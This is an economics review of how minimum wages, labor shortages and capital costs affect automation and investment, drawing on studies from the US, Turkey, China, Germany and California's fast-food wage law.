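- A manager can merge two jobs. If a shop replaces a cashier and a shelf stocker with one person who does both, a routine job vanishes from the statistics.
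- Manufacturers can move routine work abroad.

The approach also depends on an accurate list of automatable jobs. If researchers wrongly include a job that no machine can yet do, its decline will look like automation. But job data cover the whole economy and reflect the effects of every type of machine, including those that no customs code or IT survey records. Together with the rise in IT budgets, they make it likely that machines took over some of the lost routine jobs, though they can't show how many.

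### Why total investment sometimes falls

Studies of firms' total capital spending, several of which Dai and Qiu review, disagree about whether minimum-wage increases raise or lower it. Gustafson and Kotter (2022) found that firms in industries with many minimum-wage workers cut investment after increases in the federal minimum, which bind only in states without a higher minimum. Cho (2021) reached a similar conclusion from state increases. Chen (2019) found that low-wage American manufacturing plants spent more on machines when the minimum wage bound them more tightly. Harasztosi and Lindner (2019) found that investment rose in Hungary, and two other teams found the same in China.

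| Study | Where | What it measured | Effect of a higher minimum wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gustafson and Kotter | American industries with many minimum-wage workers | Total capital investment | Lower |
| Cho | United States, state increases | Total capital investment | Lower |
| Chen | American manufacturing plants, 1991–2013 | Spending on machinery | Higher |
| Harasztosi and Lindner | Hungary | Capital investment | Higher |
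| Dai and Qiu | American shops, hotels and restaurants | IT budgets | Higher |

The scale effect is the most obvious way to reconcile the findings. The simplest explanation would be that restaurants and shops lose a lot of business when wages rise, while factories lose little.

Under that account, a higher minimum wage should reduce investment more at factories than at restaurants, but Chen found the opposite. When a state raises its minimum wage, every restaurant in a town faces the same increase, so diners have few places to go to avoid the higher prices. A factory competes with factories in other states and countries where wages haven't changed, so its customers can leave more easily and the scale effect should be stronger.

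A better explanation is that factories and restaurant chains buy different kinds of capital. Most of a factory's machinery spending goes on equipment that can do workers' tasks. A restaurant chain's capital is mostly buildings, kitchens and furniture, which are useless without staff, and its spending on them depends on how many branches it opens.

The formula s × (σ − η) applies to each kind of capital, with its own elasticity of substitution. Suppose labor is 30% of a chain's costs and customers buy 0.5% less for each 1% rise in price. Suppose also that σ is 0.2 for buildings, which are a poor substitute for workers, and 2 for IT. A 10% wage rise then reduces the stock of buildings by 0.9% and increases the stock of IT by 4.5%. If the chain has $95 million of buildings and $5 million of IT, its total capital falls by about $630,000 even though its IT stock grows. Gustafson and Kotter would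 record a decline at this chain, while Dai and Qiu would record an increase.

With these numbers, IT rises by much less than the 22.4% in the border study. This is partly because the formula describes the stock of equipment, while the study's figure is for yearly budgets. A business that replaces a quarter of its computers each year and wants 5% more of them has to buy 20% more than usual that year. Purchases should then fall back towards normal, but the budgets stayed high for three years. Either the businesses added equipment gradually, or the true substitution between IT and low-wage labor is stronger than in the example.

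Investment could also fall because higher wages reduce profits, which leaves firms that pay for equipment out of their own earnings with less to spend, no matter how much the equipment would save them. This would affect spending on both new branches and new computers, so it cannot by itself explain why IT budgets rose, but it could add to the decline in total investment.

### Turkey, China and Germany

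Minimum-wage increases in the United States are usually small, but in 2016 Turkey raised its minimum wage by 33.5% in one step. The increase covered the whole country, so researchers could not compare neighboring areas with different minimum wages. *The Impact of Minimum Wage Shock on Robot Adaption in Turkey* (Akgunduz, Aytun and Cilasun, 2024) compares manufacturers by the share of their workers who earned about the minimum wage in 2015. On average, firms with a higher share were not significantly more likely to import robots after the increase.

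Small firms dominate that average, and they almost never buy robots. Only 716 of 465,587 Turkish manufacturers (0.15%) had ever imported one, compared with 258 of the 2,006 manufacturers with at least 250 employees (13%). When Akgunduz and colleagues separated firms by size, they found a positive effect for medium-sized firms and a larger one for large firms. Large firms that were more exposed to the increase also later imported more robots, and both responses grew gradually over the following years.

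The size of the effect is unclear. The paper reports that "a one-point increase" in the share of minimum-wage workers makes a large firm 2.7% more likely to import robots (2% in the main text) and a medium-sized firm 0.4% more likely. Given the paper's statistical model, the figure more plausibly compares a firm where everybody earns the minimum with one where nobody does. On that reading, a large firm with 40% of its staff on the minimum would be about one percentage point more likely to import robots than one with 5%. If the figure instead meant 2.7 percentage points for each percentage point of staff, a large firm with ten points more minimum-wage workers would be 27 points more likely to import robots, which is twice the share of large firms that had ever done so.

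Turkish firms that import robots also employ few minimum-wage workers. Only 4.8% of their workers earned the minimum wage, compared with more than 40% of all employees. The firms with the strongest reason to replace minimum-wage workers are therefore mostly unable to buy robots.

In *Labor costs and the adoption of robots in China*, Fan, Hu and Tang (2021) compared Chinese firms in neighboring cities on either side of a provincial border. They found that the minimum wage had a negligible effect on robot adoption from 2004 to 2007. From 2008 to 2012, however, a 10% higher minimum wage raised the probability of adopting robots by 0.11 percentage points, or 11 firms in 10,000. The American estimate of an 8% relative increase would also equal about 0.11 percentage points if about 1.4% of American manufacturers adopted robots.

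Perhaps few Chinese firms were near the break-even point in the earlier years and more were near it later. This is a conjecture, because China's economy changed in many other ways around 2008.

Freeman, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The cause and consequence of robot adoption in China*, studied 2001 to 2012, when China imported more than 80% of its robots, so customs records track adoption better there than in many countries. They too found that higher minimum wages increased adoption. In an earlier version of the paper, Freeman and colleagues reported larger effects for large firms and for industries with much routine work, as in Turkey. They also reported that firms which adopted robots went on to employ more people. This is compatible with automation, because a firm can replace workers in some tasks and still grow enough to hire others. It is also little evidence about employment at competitors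 without robots, which may have lost business.

Germany introduced a national minimum wage in 2015. Deng and colleagues asked manufacturing plants directly about their robots, because import records would miss the many robots made in Germany. The share of plants with robots rose from 5.2% in 2014 to 8.2% in 2018, and plants that had to raise wages because of the new law were more likely to adopt them. The researchers call this evidence "suggestive", because these plants differed from others in ways that might also affect adoption.

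The German survey is more informative about whether plants keep their robots. Of 616 plants that used robots at some point between 2014 and 2018, only two reported getting rid of all of them. This fits the expectation that firms stay automated once they have paid for installation, even if inflation later erodes the higher minimum wage.

### California's $20 fast-food wage

On April 1, 2024, California's minimum wage for large fast-food chains rose to $20 an hour, while the minimum for other employers was $16. Fast food seems a good place to look for automation because ordering kiosks already exist. Dai and Qiu mention that Wendy's began installing them in 2017 after its labor costs had risen. But economists who have evaluated the California law have mostly counted jobs, so the evidence on automation is indirect.

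Their estimates of job losses also differ. *Employment Effects of California's Fast Food Minimum Wage* estimates that fast-food employment fell 3% after one year in one official dataset and 1.5% in another, and about 3.5% in both after two years. Pandit (2025), in *Simply Can't Wait*, found an 8% decline in on-site staff, counting phones that stayed in a restaurant for more than four hours as employees. This method would count a worker as gone if a manager cut the worker's shift from five hours to three.

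Dube (2026), in *Labor Market Effects of California's $20 Fast-Food Minimum Wage*, is more skeptical of job losses. Across 32 versions of the analysis, the estimated change in employment for each 1% rise in workers' actual pay ranged from −0.29% to +0.26%. Much of the dispute is over the choice of comparison group. In *We Just Created More Than 1,000 Synthetic Controls* (October 2026), Clemens, Edwards and colleagues built more than 1,000 such groups, each a weighted mix of other places that stands in for what California would have looked like without the law.

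Businesses inside California are an imperfect comparison group because the law may have affected them too. The Cato Institute's *Did California's Fast Food Minimum Wage Reduce Employment?* estimates that full-service restaurants, which the law did not cover, cut employment by 1.55% to 2.75%, possibly because they had to compete with fast-food chains for staff. Pandit's comparison group included such restaurants. If they were also shrinking, that would tend to make the 8% an underestimate.

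Employers can cut jobs without automating them. *The CA Minimum Wage Increase* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, attributes the job losses to higher prices and lower demand, "not robots replacing workers". This is the scale effect, and the post's figures allow a rough check. It reports that most workers got a raise of 8%, well below the 25% increase in the minimum, and that prices for food away from home rose by 3.3–3.6%. If customers buy 1% less for each 1% rise in price, sales fall by about 3.5%. Employment also fell by about 3.5% after two years, so restaurants would be serving about as much food per worker as before, which gives no sign of automation.

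The result of this check depends heavily on how customers respond to higher prices. If they buy only 0.5% less for each 1% rise in price, lower sales account for half of the job losses, and the other half could come from kiosks, leaner staffing or employees working harder. Fast-food prices also probably rose more than restaurant prices in general, so lower sales would account for more of the losses and machines for less.

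The law may even have removed one motive for automating. Dube found that turnover fell sharply. Lower turnover means less spending on recruitment and training, so the full cost of employing someone rose by less than the wage.

The chains could still have responded by installing kiosks, possibly in every state at once. It would help to know when each branch installed its kiosks and the share of orders that customers place on them.

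### Size, delay and the firms that respond

A 10% wage increase changes the relative cost of a worker and a machine as much as a 9% fall in the machine's cost. If robots became 3% cheaper per year, a 10% increase in the minimum wage would lead a firm to buy a robot about three years earlier than it otherwise would have. This helps explain why the measured effects of minimum-wage increases on robot adoption are real but small in absolute terms.

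How many jobs that affects depends on how many are close to break-even. *What work can robots do?* (2026), from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, estimates that robots can do three-quarters of physical tasks in the United States, mostly in limited settings, but compete with workers on cost for only 0.3% of all job tasks. If robot prices keep falling as they have, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%, an average increase of about a quarter of a percentage point per year. Even if a wage increase applied to every worker, bringing automation forward by three years would affect less than 1% of tasks.

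How soon employers automate after a minimum-wage increase depends on the equipment. American shops and restaurants raised their IT budgets within a year, while Turkish manufacturers added robots gradually. Computers need little installation, but a robot may require a new production line. Two years of data from California are therefore enough to show changes in ordering software, provided someone measures them, but may be too short for more elaborate kitchen machinery.

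The type of equipment also affects which firms respond. For robots in Turkey and China, the effect is strongest among large firms, which can spread the installation cost over more output. For IT in American services, it is strongest among companies with 50 to 499 employees, possibly because they have enough staff to justify a new system and many haven't bought one yet. If so, even smaller firms should respond as technology becomes cheaper and simpler, provided that the technology can do the tasks of the workers whose wages rise. This condition seriously limits the effect for language models, since minimum wages mainly affect people who cook, clean and serve customers in person.

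## Do labor shortages speed up automation?

When employers can't find enough workers at the pay they offer, they may turn to machines even if wages hardly move. The British economic historian H. J. Habakkuk made the best-known version of this argument in 1962, claiming that American industry mechanized faster than British industry in the 19th century because workers were scarcer in the United States. Acemoglu quotes Habakkuk in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* (2010) as saying that the American entrepreneur had "a greater inducement than his British counterpart to replace labour by machines".

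Robert Allen, another economic historian, has argued much the same about Britain's Industrial Revolution. Wages in Britain were high in the 18th century, and new cotton machines such as the spinning jenny spread quickly there but slowly in France and India, where the labor they saved was cheap.

Comparisons between whole countries are weak evidence, since Britain and India differed in many other ways. *Fighting for Growth* compares places within industrializing England. Employers adopted more labor-saving machines where the armed forces recruited heavily. Recruiters may have favored places that were already unusual, so the researchers focused on the navy and used only the differences in recruitment that came from how easily warships could reach each part of the coast. A coast that suits warships may also suit merchant ships, and trade could have encouraged mechanization too. But naval recruitment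 was only weakly linked to technologies that did not save labor, which makes general prosperity a less likely explanation.

### When scarcity discourages new technology

Acemoglu found that Habakkuk's reasoning often fails. Scarcity makes workers more expensive, which gives firms a reason to save labor, but it also leaves fewer people to use a new technology and reduces the profits from adopting it. The result depends on how the technology changes the marginal product of labor, which is the extra output from adding one more worker. Scarcity encourages the adoption of technologies that lower it, which Acemoglu calls "strongly labor saving", and discourages the adoption of those that raise it, which he calls "strongly labor complementary".

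In a hypothetical warehouse, each worker packs 100 boxes a day. A robot could pack 500 a day, but it would take the easy boxes, and each worker would pack only 80 a day because the remaining boxes are awkward. A conveyor belt would pack no boxes but would let each worker pack 130 a day.

| Workers | Boxes a day with neither machine | Extra boxes with the robot | Extra boxes with the conveyor |
|---|---|---|---|
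| 10 | 1,000 | 300 | 300 |
| 5 | 500 | 400 | 150 |

Suppose the robot costs the value of 350 boxes a day and the conveyor costs the value of 200. A warehouse with ten workers buys only the conveyor, and one with five buys only the robot.

The example assumes that packing a box is always worth the same. If a shortage across the industry raised the price of packing by more than a third, the conveyor would be worthwhile for the smaller warehouse too. A labor shortage is therefore less likely to discourage firms from adopting a technology when customers will pay a lot more rather than go without.

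Acemoglu shows that technology tends to be labor saving in models where machines take over workers' tasks, as in the model he built with Restrepo. Most standard growth models assume the opposite. He notes that the long rise in wages suggests that new technology has usually made labor more valuable. Under his result, labor scarcity can speed up technological progress in one industry or period and slow it down in another.

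Such a change happened in American factories. Lafortune, Lewis and Tessada (2019), in *People and Machines*, used immigration into American counties between 1860 and 1930 to estimate how factories combined capital with different kinds of workers. At first, capital complemented both groups, but low-skilled workers more than high-skilled ones. Around 1890, it shifted toward the high-skilled. The earlier pattern counts against Habakkuk's claim, at least for the decades just after 1860, because a shortage of low-skilled workers should then have made factory owners want less machinery.

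### When farm workers left

Farms provide some of the clearest evidence, because American growers have twice lost a large part of their workforce for reasons unrelated to new machinery. Starting in 1942, the bracero program brought Mexican laborers to American farms for a few weeks or months at a time, eventually almost half a million a year. The government ended the program on December 31, 1964, hoping to raise the pay and employment of American farm workers.

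Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2018), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, collected archival records of where the braceros had worked. In 1955, braceros made up more than 20% of hired seasonal workers in six states, including California and Texas, while many other states had none. The researchers calculated that in a state where braceros were 30% of the workforce, wages should have risen by about 12% if farmers changed nothing else, or about 3% if farmers bought more of the equipment they already used.

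Wages rose no faster in the exposed states than elsewhere, and the estimates are precise enough to rule out both predictions. American workers did not take the vacant jobs either. Growers' responses varied by crop.

Tomato growers had been able to buy a harvesting machine that roughly doubled output per worker since the late 1950s, but few used it. California growers adopted it in large numbers as soon as the bracero program for Mexican farmworkers ended, while growers in Ohio, who were not affected by the change, did not. Clemens, Lewis and Postel also found signs of faster mechanization in cotton and sugar beets.

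Growers of asparagus, strawberries, lettuce and several other crops had no comparable machine to buy. Production of five of the six such crops the researchers tracked fell sharply in the exposed states and stayed low. Tomato and cotton production dipped only briefly. The shortage of workers therefore sped up automation only where a suitable machine already existed, and farmers of other crops grew less.

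The direct comparison for tomatoes covers only two states, but the production figures cover many more and are consistent with the same explanation. In Congress, support for the program fell only among representatives of states that did not depend on it. This is evidence against the idea that growers let the program end because they knew harvesters would soon replace the workers.

Labor costs could still have mattered even though wages stayed flat. In the researchers' model, growers buy more harvesters as soon as pay starts to rise. They then need fewer pickers, which holds pay down. Anyone who looked for automation only where wages had risen would have missed what happened in California.

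The Great Mississippi Flood of 1927 also drove away farm workers and, more slowly, changed how farmers worked. The river broke its levees in 145 places and flooded 26,000 square miles. White planters there had long relied on low-paid Black workers and tried to keep them from leaving with restrictive laws and the threat of violence. After the flood, many Black families endured abuse in relief camps and then left for good.

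*When the Levee Breaks* (Hornbeck and Naidu, 2014) compares 163 counties by how much of their land had flooded. By 1930, the Black share of the population had fallen 14% in flooded counties relative to dry ones. By 1940, the value of their farm machinery had risen 46% to 81% relative to dry counties, depending on which other differences the researchers took into account. Their farms had also become larger.

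Flooded counties had no clear lead over others in modern farm equipment in 1930, but a large gap later opened and lasted until at least 1970. If farmers had only been replacing equipment the flood destroyed, the gap should have appeared at once and then closed as farmers elsewhere replaced their own machines. Counties near other big Southern rivers, which had not flooded, showed no similar change.

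But the total number of people in flooded counties hardly changed, because white newcomers roughly replaced the Black residents who left. The planters lost an unusually cheap and captive workforce, but there was no general lack of people. Hornbeck and Naidu had no county wage data, so they could not measure the rise in labor costs.

### Immigration and aging

If labor shortages speed up automation, factories with plentiful labor should automate less. *Immigration, Skill Mix, and Capital Skill Complementarity* (Lewis, 2011) tested this in American manufacturing during the 1980s and 1990s. Immigrants tend to settle where earlier immigrants live, so the supply of low-skilled workers grew faster in some cities for reasons that had little to do with local factories. Plants in those cities added significantly less machinery per unit of output than plants elsewhere, despite starting with similar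 plans.

An earlier working paper, *Immigration, Skill Mix, and the Choice of Technique*, reports the same pattern among plants within narrow industries, using surveys from 1988 and 1993. This makes it unlikely that immigrants just settled in cities whose industries had little use for automation. Lewis also found that the machinery replaced the least-skilled workers but complemented workers with middling skills, so a shortage of machine operators could have slowed automation in the same plants where a shortage of laborers sped it up.

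Population aging creates a labor shortage that lasts for decades. In *Demographics and Automation* (2022), Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that aging leaves industry short of the middle-aged workers who do most manual production work. Countries whose workforces aged faster between the early 1990s and the mid-2010s added more robots per worker, and aging alone accounts for about 35% of the variation between countries in robot adoption. Acemoglu and Restrepo also predicted each country's aging from birth rates decades earlier, which robots could not have affected.

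Aging helps explain why South Korea and Japan have more robots per worker than the United States even though their wages are lower. But it leaves about 65% of the variation unexplained. Finland, for example, has one of Europe's older populations but fewer robots per worker than China.

Part of the 35% may also reflect something else that aging countries share, most obviously their mix of industries. Benmelech and Zator (2023), in *Robots and Firm Investment*, found that robot use varies mostly by industry. Using birth rates from decades ago rules out the possibility that robots caused aging, but countries with low birth rates may also have happened to build more car factories. Acemoglu and Restrepo support the link to aging with a similar pattern inside the United States, where areas that aged faster have more firms that install robots.

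### Firms that cannot find workers

Benmelech and Zator also looked at individual employers, using a large official survey of German workplaces. In 2014, firms reported whether they had difficulty finding workers. Two years later, they rated from 1 to 10 how well equipped they were with automation and digital technology compared with others in their industry.

Firms that had been short of workers rated themselves higher by 10% to 15% of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely the ratings vary. If the ratings follow a bell curve, that modest difference would move a firm from the middle of its industry to about the 55th percentile. A measure based on how many robots firms added between 2014 and 2018 gave a similar result.

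A booming firm might both run short of workers and buy more technology, even if the shortage didn't cause the purchase, so Benmelech and Zator used the share of other firms in the district that were short of workers. Technology adoption was higher where that share was higher, and the link was even stronger among firms that exported at least a fifth of their output, which depend less on local demand.

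Firms that complained of high labor costs, however, did not adopt more technology. This seems to contradict the cost comparison, but Benmelech and Zator suggest that Germany's wage agreements may keep pay from rising when workers are scarce, so the shortage shows up as vacancies. An employer with a vacancy compares the machine's cost with the value of the work left undone. In the earlier example, a firm with a 12% hurdle rate would not spend $27,000 a year on a machine to replace $25,000 of labor. But if the job stayed empty and the missing work was worth $30,000 to the firm, it would buy the machine.

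Automation that fills vacancies doesn't necessarily displace workers. Over five years, employment grew ten percentage points more at German firms that used robots than at those that didn't, though fast-growing firms may be more likely to buy robots.

Labor shortages have had little effect on total investment through robot purchases, because firms spend so little on robots. Benmelech and Zator estimate that robots make up less than 0.30% of equipment spending across nine developed countries. Even if a shortage doubled robot spending, total equipment spending would rise by less than 0.30%. Firms spend about €11 per worker per year on robots, compared with €848 on computing and communications equipment and €1,722 on software and data.

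### Buying a machine and inventing one

The tomato growers could respond at once because the harvester already existed. Inventing a machine takes much longer. Mechanical cotton picking was technically feasible in the 1920s, but it took two more decades to become practical for many farmers. Plant breeders first had to develop cotton whose bolls opened more evenly, and gins had to handle the extra trash that machines picked up. The share of the main American cotton crop harvested by machine then rose from 8% in 1950 to 78% in 1964.

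A local labor shortage may be enough to make a farmer buy a machine but too small to make anybody invent one. Hornbeck and Naidu think this was true of the shortage after the 1927 flood. An inventor has to recover development costs from many buyers, so wages across the whole market matter more than local ones.

*Induced Automation* (2021), by Dechezleprêtre, Hémous, Olsen and Zanella, examines how the number of automation patents changed with low-skill wages over 12 years. The researchers identified these patents by searching the text of machinery patents for words that indicate automation. Because machinery makers sell in many countries, the study included wages in each firm's foreign markets as well as at home. According to a summary by ITIF, an American technology-policy think tank, a 1% rise in a country's low-skill wages is associated with 2% to 3% more automation patents in that country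 and 4% to 5% more abroad. Patents for other kinds of machinery responded less.

These elasticities are large. A 5% rise in low-skill wages would be associated with 10% to 15% more automation patents at home. But many patents never lead to a machine that is sold. Text searches can also misclassify ordinary improvements as labor-saving.

Nain and Wang (2025), summarized by the Cato Institute, used American data from 1987 to 2017 to compare automation patents in the two years before and after each minimum wage increase. The average increase was 13.4%. Larger increases led firms headquartered in the state to apply for more automation patents, but not more patents of other kinds. When the researchers compared the two sides of a state border, automation patents rose only on the side where the minimum wage went up.

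That border result is hard to reconcile with the finding that inventors respond strongly to wages abroad. If machinery makers respond to their customers' wages, which side of a state line they are on should matter little. The most plausible explanation is that small firms accounted for the increase, since they are more likely to have local customers or to invent machines for their own use.

Two years is also a short time to develop an invention. Firms may have already had nearly finished ideas that higher wages made worth patenting. They may also have started early, because states often announce minimum-wage increases well in advance, but Nain and Wang found no rise in automation patents before the increases. Their result is therefore better evidence that higher wages affect which ideas firms pursue than that higher wages lead to new machines within two years.

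Labor scarcity can also benefit the economy more when it leads to new inventions than when it leads firms to buy existing machines. Acemoglu shows that when competitive firms choose among existing technologies, a small change caused by scarcity adds nothing to output after subtracting the technology's cost. Similarly, automating a task near the break-even point adds almost nothing to productivity. The flooded counties fit this result, because farmland there did not jump in value when planters turned to machinery. Scarcity brings a net gain only if the technology has benefits beyond the firm that chooses it, as when an inventor develops a better machine and sells it to a whole industry.

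### Shortages and AI

There is still little good evidence that hiring difficulties or limits on immigration lead firms to use AI. The closest substitute is Benmelech and Zator's analysis of other digital technologies, such as data processing and networks. In retail and hospitality, firms that were short of workers adopted more of these technologies. In finance, education, health and professional services, such firms adopted less, which suggests that the technologies mostly made workers there more productive.

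The German data come from 2016 and 2017, before modern language models, but the industries in the second group include many of the office jobs that AI affects most. Whether shortages now encourage AI adoption in those industries depends on how firms use it. An AI agent that handles insurance claims from start to finish resembles the warehouse robot, so an insurer that can't hire claims staff has more reason to buy it. An assistant that helps each lawyer draft faster is more like the conveyor, so a firm with fewer lawyers benefits less from it, unless clients will pay much more for the work. As AI agents become able to finish longer tasks alone, more uses should shift from helping workers to doing the work in their place.

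Most employers that turn to AI use existing models rather than develop their own, so they can respond quickly to a labor shortage. But a shortage in one town or trade should have little effect on how fast the models improve, because providers sell the same ones worldwide.

A tight labor market can also slow the adoption of AI. Lack of skills or training was the most common reason euro area firms gave for not making significant use of AI. A hospital that can't find enough clerks may want software to do their work, but it still needs somebody to connect the software to its records and check the results. If people who can do that are scarce too, the installation will be delayed.

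## How much does business investment respond to the cost of capital?

The yearly cost of a machine, known as its user cost, depends on interest rates, taxes and equipment prices. Economists have struggled to find its effect on investment in data, although textbooks treat it as a main determinant. The economist Olivier Blanchard wrote in 1986 that getting the user cost to show up at all took "more than the usual amount of econometric ingenuity" (quoted in Hambur and La Cava, 2018, *Do Interest Rates Affect Business Investment?*).

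### Why interest rates matter less for computers than for buildings

If a firm expects a machine's price p to stay the same, the machine's annual user cost is p(r + d), where r is the required return and d is the share of its value the machine loses each year. A one-point rise in r adds 1% of the purchase price to that cost, an increase of 1/(r + d) percent with r and d written as decimals. At a required return of 8%, equipment that loses 25% of its value a year has a user cost of 33% of its price, so the rise increases that cost by about 3%. A building that loses 3% a year has a user cost of 11% of its price, so the same rise increases it by about 9%.

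The table applies this to American depreciation rates from Howes and von Ende-Becker's *Monetary Policy and Intangible Investment* and adds two cases for equipment that loses value quickly.

| Asset | Loss of value per year | Yearly cost per $100 at r = 8% | Increase when r rises to 9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings and other structures | 3% | $11 | 9.1% |
| Average equipment | 13% | $21 | 4.8% |
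| Software, research and other intellectual property | 24% | $32 | 3.1% |
| Short-lived equipment | 25% | $33 | 3.0% |
| The same, if its price also falls 10% a year | 25% | $43 | 2.3% |

A firm that buys computers or software has to earn back most of the price within a few years, even if it can borrow at a low interest rate. In the last row of the table, a one-point rise in r costs the firm about as much as it gains by waiting three months for prices to fall. Interest rates should therefore have little influence on when a firm replaces its computers, and more on whether it constructs a building to house them. An AI data center requires investment in both the computers and the building.

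This calculation gives only the change in cost. How firms respond depends on the user cost elasticity, which is the percentage change in the stock of capital that follows a 1% change in its user cost.

### Estimates from company accounts

Many economic models assume that the capital stock has an elasticity of −1 with respect to the user cost of capital, meaning that a 1% rise in the cost reduces the stock by about 1%. *How responsive is business capital formation to its user cost?* (Chirinko, Fazzari and Meyer, 1999) gives a preferred estimate of about −0.25. At that value, a one-percentage-point rise in interest rates eventually reduces the stock of short-lived equipment by about 0.8% and the stock of buildings by about 2.3%.

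An earlier version of the paper, *What Do Micro Data Reveal About the User Cost Elasticity?* (1996), shows how much the estimate depends on the method. Chirinko and colleagues first used national totals, as most researchers had, and found no reliable effect of user cost on investment. They then matched the accounts of 4,095 American companies, which made about half of the country's business investment, with the user costs of 26 types of asset. A simple comparison of these companies gave an elasticity of −0.66.

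Part of that effect came from cash, because abolishing a tax credit makes a machine more expensive and also leaves the firm with less money to buy one. After allowing for each firm's usual rate of investment and its cash flow, the estimate was −0.50. Causation can also run in the other direction, since an investment boom can push up interest rates and machine prices. Correcting for this, and leaving out time lags that added only noise, brought the estimate to between −0.18 and −0.25.

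The smaller figure is the better guide to how much capital firms eventually want. But a firm that runs short of cash may buy its machines two years later than planned, so the cash effect also matters for the pace of deployment. The price effect takes time too. Chirinko and colleagues found no significant response in the year when costs changed, and most of the response came over the following two years.

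Researchers who study large tax reforms usually estimate larger responses. In *Tax Policy and Heterogeneous Investment Behavior*, Zwick and Mahon (2017) cite a survey of these studies that puts the elasticity between −0.5 and −1. A large reform changes costs by a lot on a known date and affects some assets much more than others, which makes the response easier to see. Some of the gap comes from different definitions. One well-known estimate of −0.66 measures the change in investment, relative to the capital stock, for a change in the level of the user cost. Chirinko and colleagues convert it into an elasticity of about −0.17, which is even smaller in magnitude than their own estimate.

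None of these estimates is specific to machines that replace workers. An average across 26 assets could combine a strong response for computers with almost none for warehouses. The restaurant chain showed a similar difference, as its stock of buildings shrank while its IT grew.

Interest rates may affect investment even less than a low elasticity for the whole user cost suggests. *The Insensitivity of Investment to Interest Rates* (Sharpe and Suarez, 2014) reports that the few researchers who estimated each component separately mostly found that the other components had sizable effects and interest rates had none. Another team replaced its measure of each firm's required return with a fixed 4% and got almost the same elasticity, so its result must have come from taxes and prices.

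The timing of interest-rate changes could explain some of this. Central banks tend to raise rates when the economy is strong and firms are investing heavily, which can hide the effect of high rates on investment. Hambur and La Cava avoided this problem by comparing companies. They used annual reports to find the interest rates that 100 listed Australian companies paid on their debt, and found that companies with cheaper debt invested more, even after accounting for risk.

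They also found that a central bank's rate can be a poor measure of what firms pay to borrow. In 2015, the interest rates companies paid on their debt ran from 4% near the bottom of the range to 10% near the top. The typical small company's rate had barely changed since 2010, although official rates had fallen.

### What finance chiefs say they would do

Sharpe and Suarez tried a more direct approach, using a September 2012 survey run by Duke University and *CFO Magazine*. The survey asked the finance chiefs of American companies how far borrowing costs would have to move before they changed their investment plans for the next year, assuming that demand and other costs stayed the same. About 540 answered.

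| Smallest change that would alter investment plans | If borrowing costs fell | If borrowing costs rose |
|---|---|---|
| Half a point | 3% | 6% |
| One point | 5% | 10% |
| Two points | 8% | 16% |
| Three points | 5% | 11% |
| More than three points | 11% | 20% |
| No change would alter them | 68% | 37% |

About 140 other firms replied that the question did not apply to them, and few of them planned to borrow. If they would also have ignored any change in borrowing costs, the share of unresponsive firms would be 74% for a fall and 51% for a rise.

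Firms that planned to borrow were 28 percentage points more likely to cut investment after some increase in rates. Among firms that would not cut, about half said they had enough cash or did not depend on new debt. Many managers seem to treat their own cash as free, though in theory the source of funds shouldn't matter.

Fast-growing firms were also less sensitive, probably because they expected returns far above the cost of a loan. In the task model, their projects would be well above the break-even point.

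The survey took place when interest rates were already very low, and some finance chiefs gave this as their reason for ignoring a further fall. The 68% figure might well have been lower if borrowing had been expensive.

A more general objection is that people are bad at predicting their own behavior, so answers to hypothetical questions might understate the true response. The September 2013 survey allowed a test, because long-term interest rates had by then risen by about a point. In that survey, 9.3% of finance chiefs reported that their firms had cut capital spending as a result of the rise. Sharpe and Suarez compare this with the 10% who had named one point as their threshold a year earlier. But the 6% who had named half a point should have cut spending too, so the prediction was really 16%, and firms had, if anything, exaggerated their sensitivity.

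The test is not conclusive. The 2013 survey asked only what effect a rate increase over the past quarter had had so far, while Chirinko and colleagues found that responses take a year or more. The answers also came from the same kind of manager, who may not notice indirect effects. For example, if a customer orders less because of higher rates and the firm then cancels the purchase of a machine, the firm's finance chief will probably blame weak demand.

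### Hurdle rates that rarely change

Many firms ignore interest rates because their hurdle rate, the minimum return they require from a project, has little to do with the cost of borrowing. In 2012, the American firms in the Duke survey had an average hurdle rate of 14.1%, when companies with middling credit ratings could borrow for ten years at about 4%. Sharpe and Suarez compared this with surveys going back to 1985 and found that the average hurdle rate had dropped by about two points while interest rates dropped by about eight. The most common hurdle rate had stayed at 15%.

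Fukui, Gormsen and Huber, in *Sticky Discount Rates*, object that such surveys asked about different kinds of rates and reached different firms, so their averages are not comparable over time. They instead collected the rates that 1,600 listed companies mentioned in conference calls with investors, so they could follow each company over time. Only 15% of firms had changed their rate after a year and a half, and 40% after five years. In 2014, the software company Intuit reported a hurdle rate of 15% and a cost of capital of about 9% or 9.5%. In 2015, the packaging company Ball said it had used 9% "for a long time", although its cost of capital had fallen below 6%.

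In the earlier example, the firm with a 12% hurdle rate turned down a machine that would have replaced $25,000 of labor a year. If market interest rates fall from 8% to 5%, the machine's yearly cost at market rates drops from $23,000 to $20,000. But the firm still calculates the cost at its 12% hurdle rate, which gives $27,000, so it doesn't buy the machine.

Fukui and colleagues suggest that a fixed, high hurdle rate may help head offices control ambitious division managers, and that it spares head offices from estimating a cost of capital that nobody can measure well. They estimate that the practice costs a firm about 5% of its value, a loss that may be worth accepting for more control over managers.

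Fixed hurdle rates also change how inflation affects investment. A firm that demands a 15% return when it expects 2% inflation requires a real return of about 13%. If expected inflation rises to 4% and the firm keeps the same hurdle rate, it requires a real return of only about 11%. More projects then qualify, even if lenders have raised their rates to match inflation. Fukui and colleagues found that firms with slow-moving hurdle rates invest more when expected inflation rises. An increase in interest rates that only keeps up with inflation might therefore not slow the purchase of machines.

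High hurdle rates are common in Britain too. *Cost of Capital and Investment* (Xue and Mann, 2026) found that the average was 10.7% among British firms that disclosed theirs, roughly four percentage points above their cost of capital in financial markets. Firms with a larger gap invested less. This is only a correlation, and the firms were mostly large, listed companies. Cautious managers may set high hurdle rates and also avoid investment for other reasons.

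### How a minority of firms can move the average

A German survey suggests that interest rates affect investment more than one might expect from the evidence so far. In December 2023, Best, Born and Menkhoff (2025), in *The impact of interest*, asked more than 3,200 firms to imagine that loan rates fell for two years with everything else unchanged. Firms that already planned to invest said that after a one-percentage-point fall they would invest, on average, about 6% more in the following year and 7% more the year after.

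Most of these firms would not have changed their plans. The average is high because those that did respond revised them by 18% to 30%. After a half-point fall, 30% of firms would respond, and if each spends 20% more, the average rises by 6%. After a four-point fall, 49% would respond, and if each spends 30% more, the average rises by about 15%.

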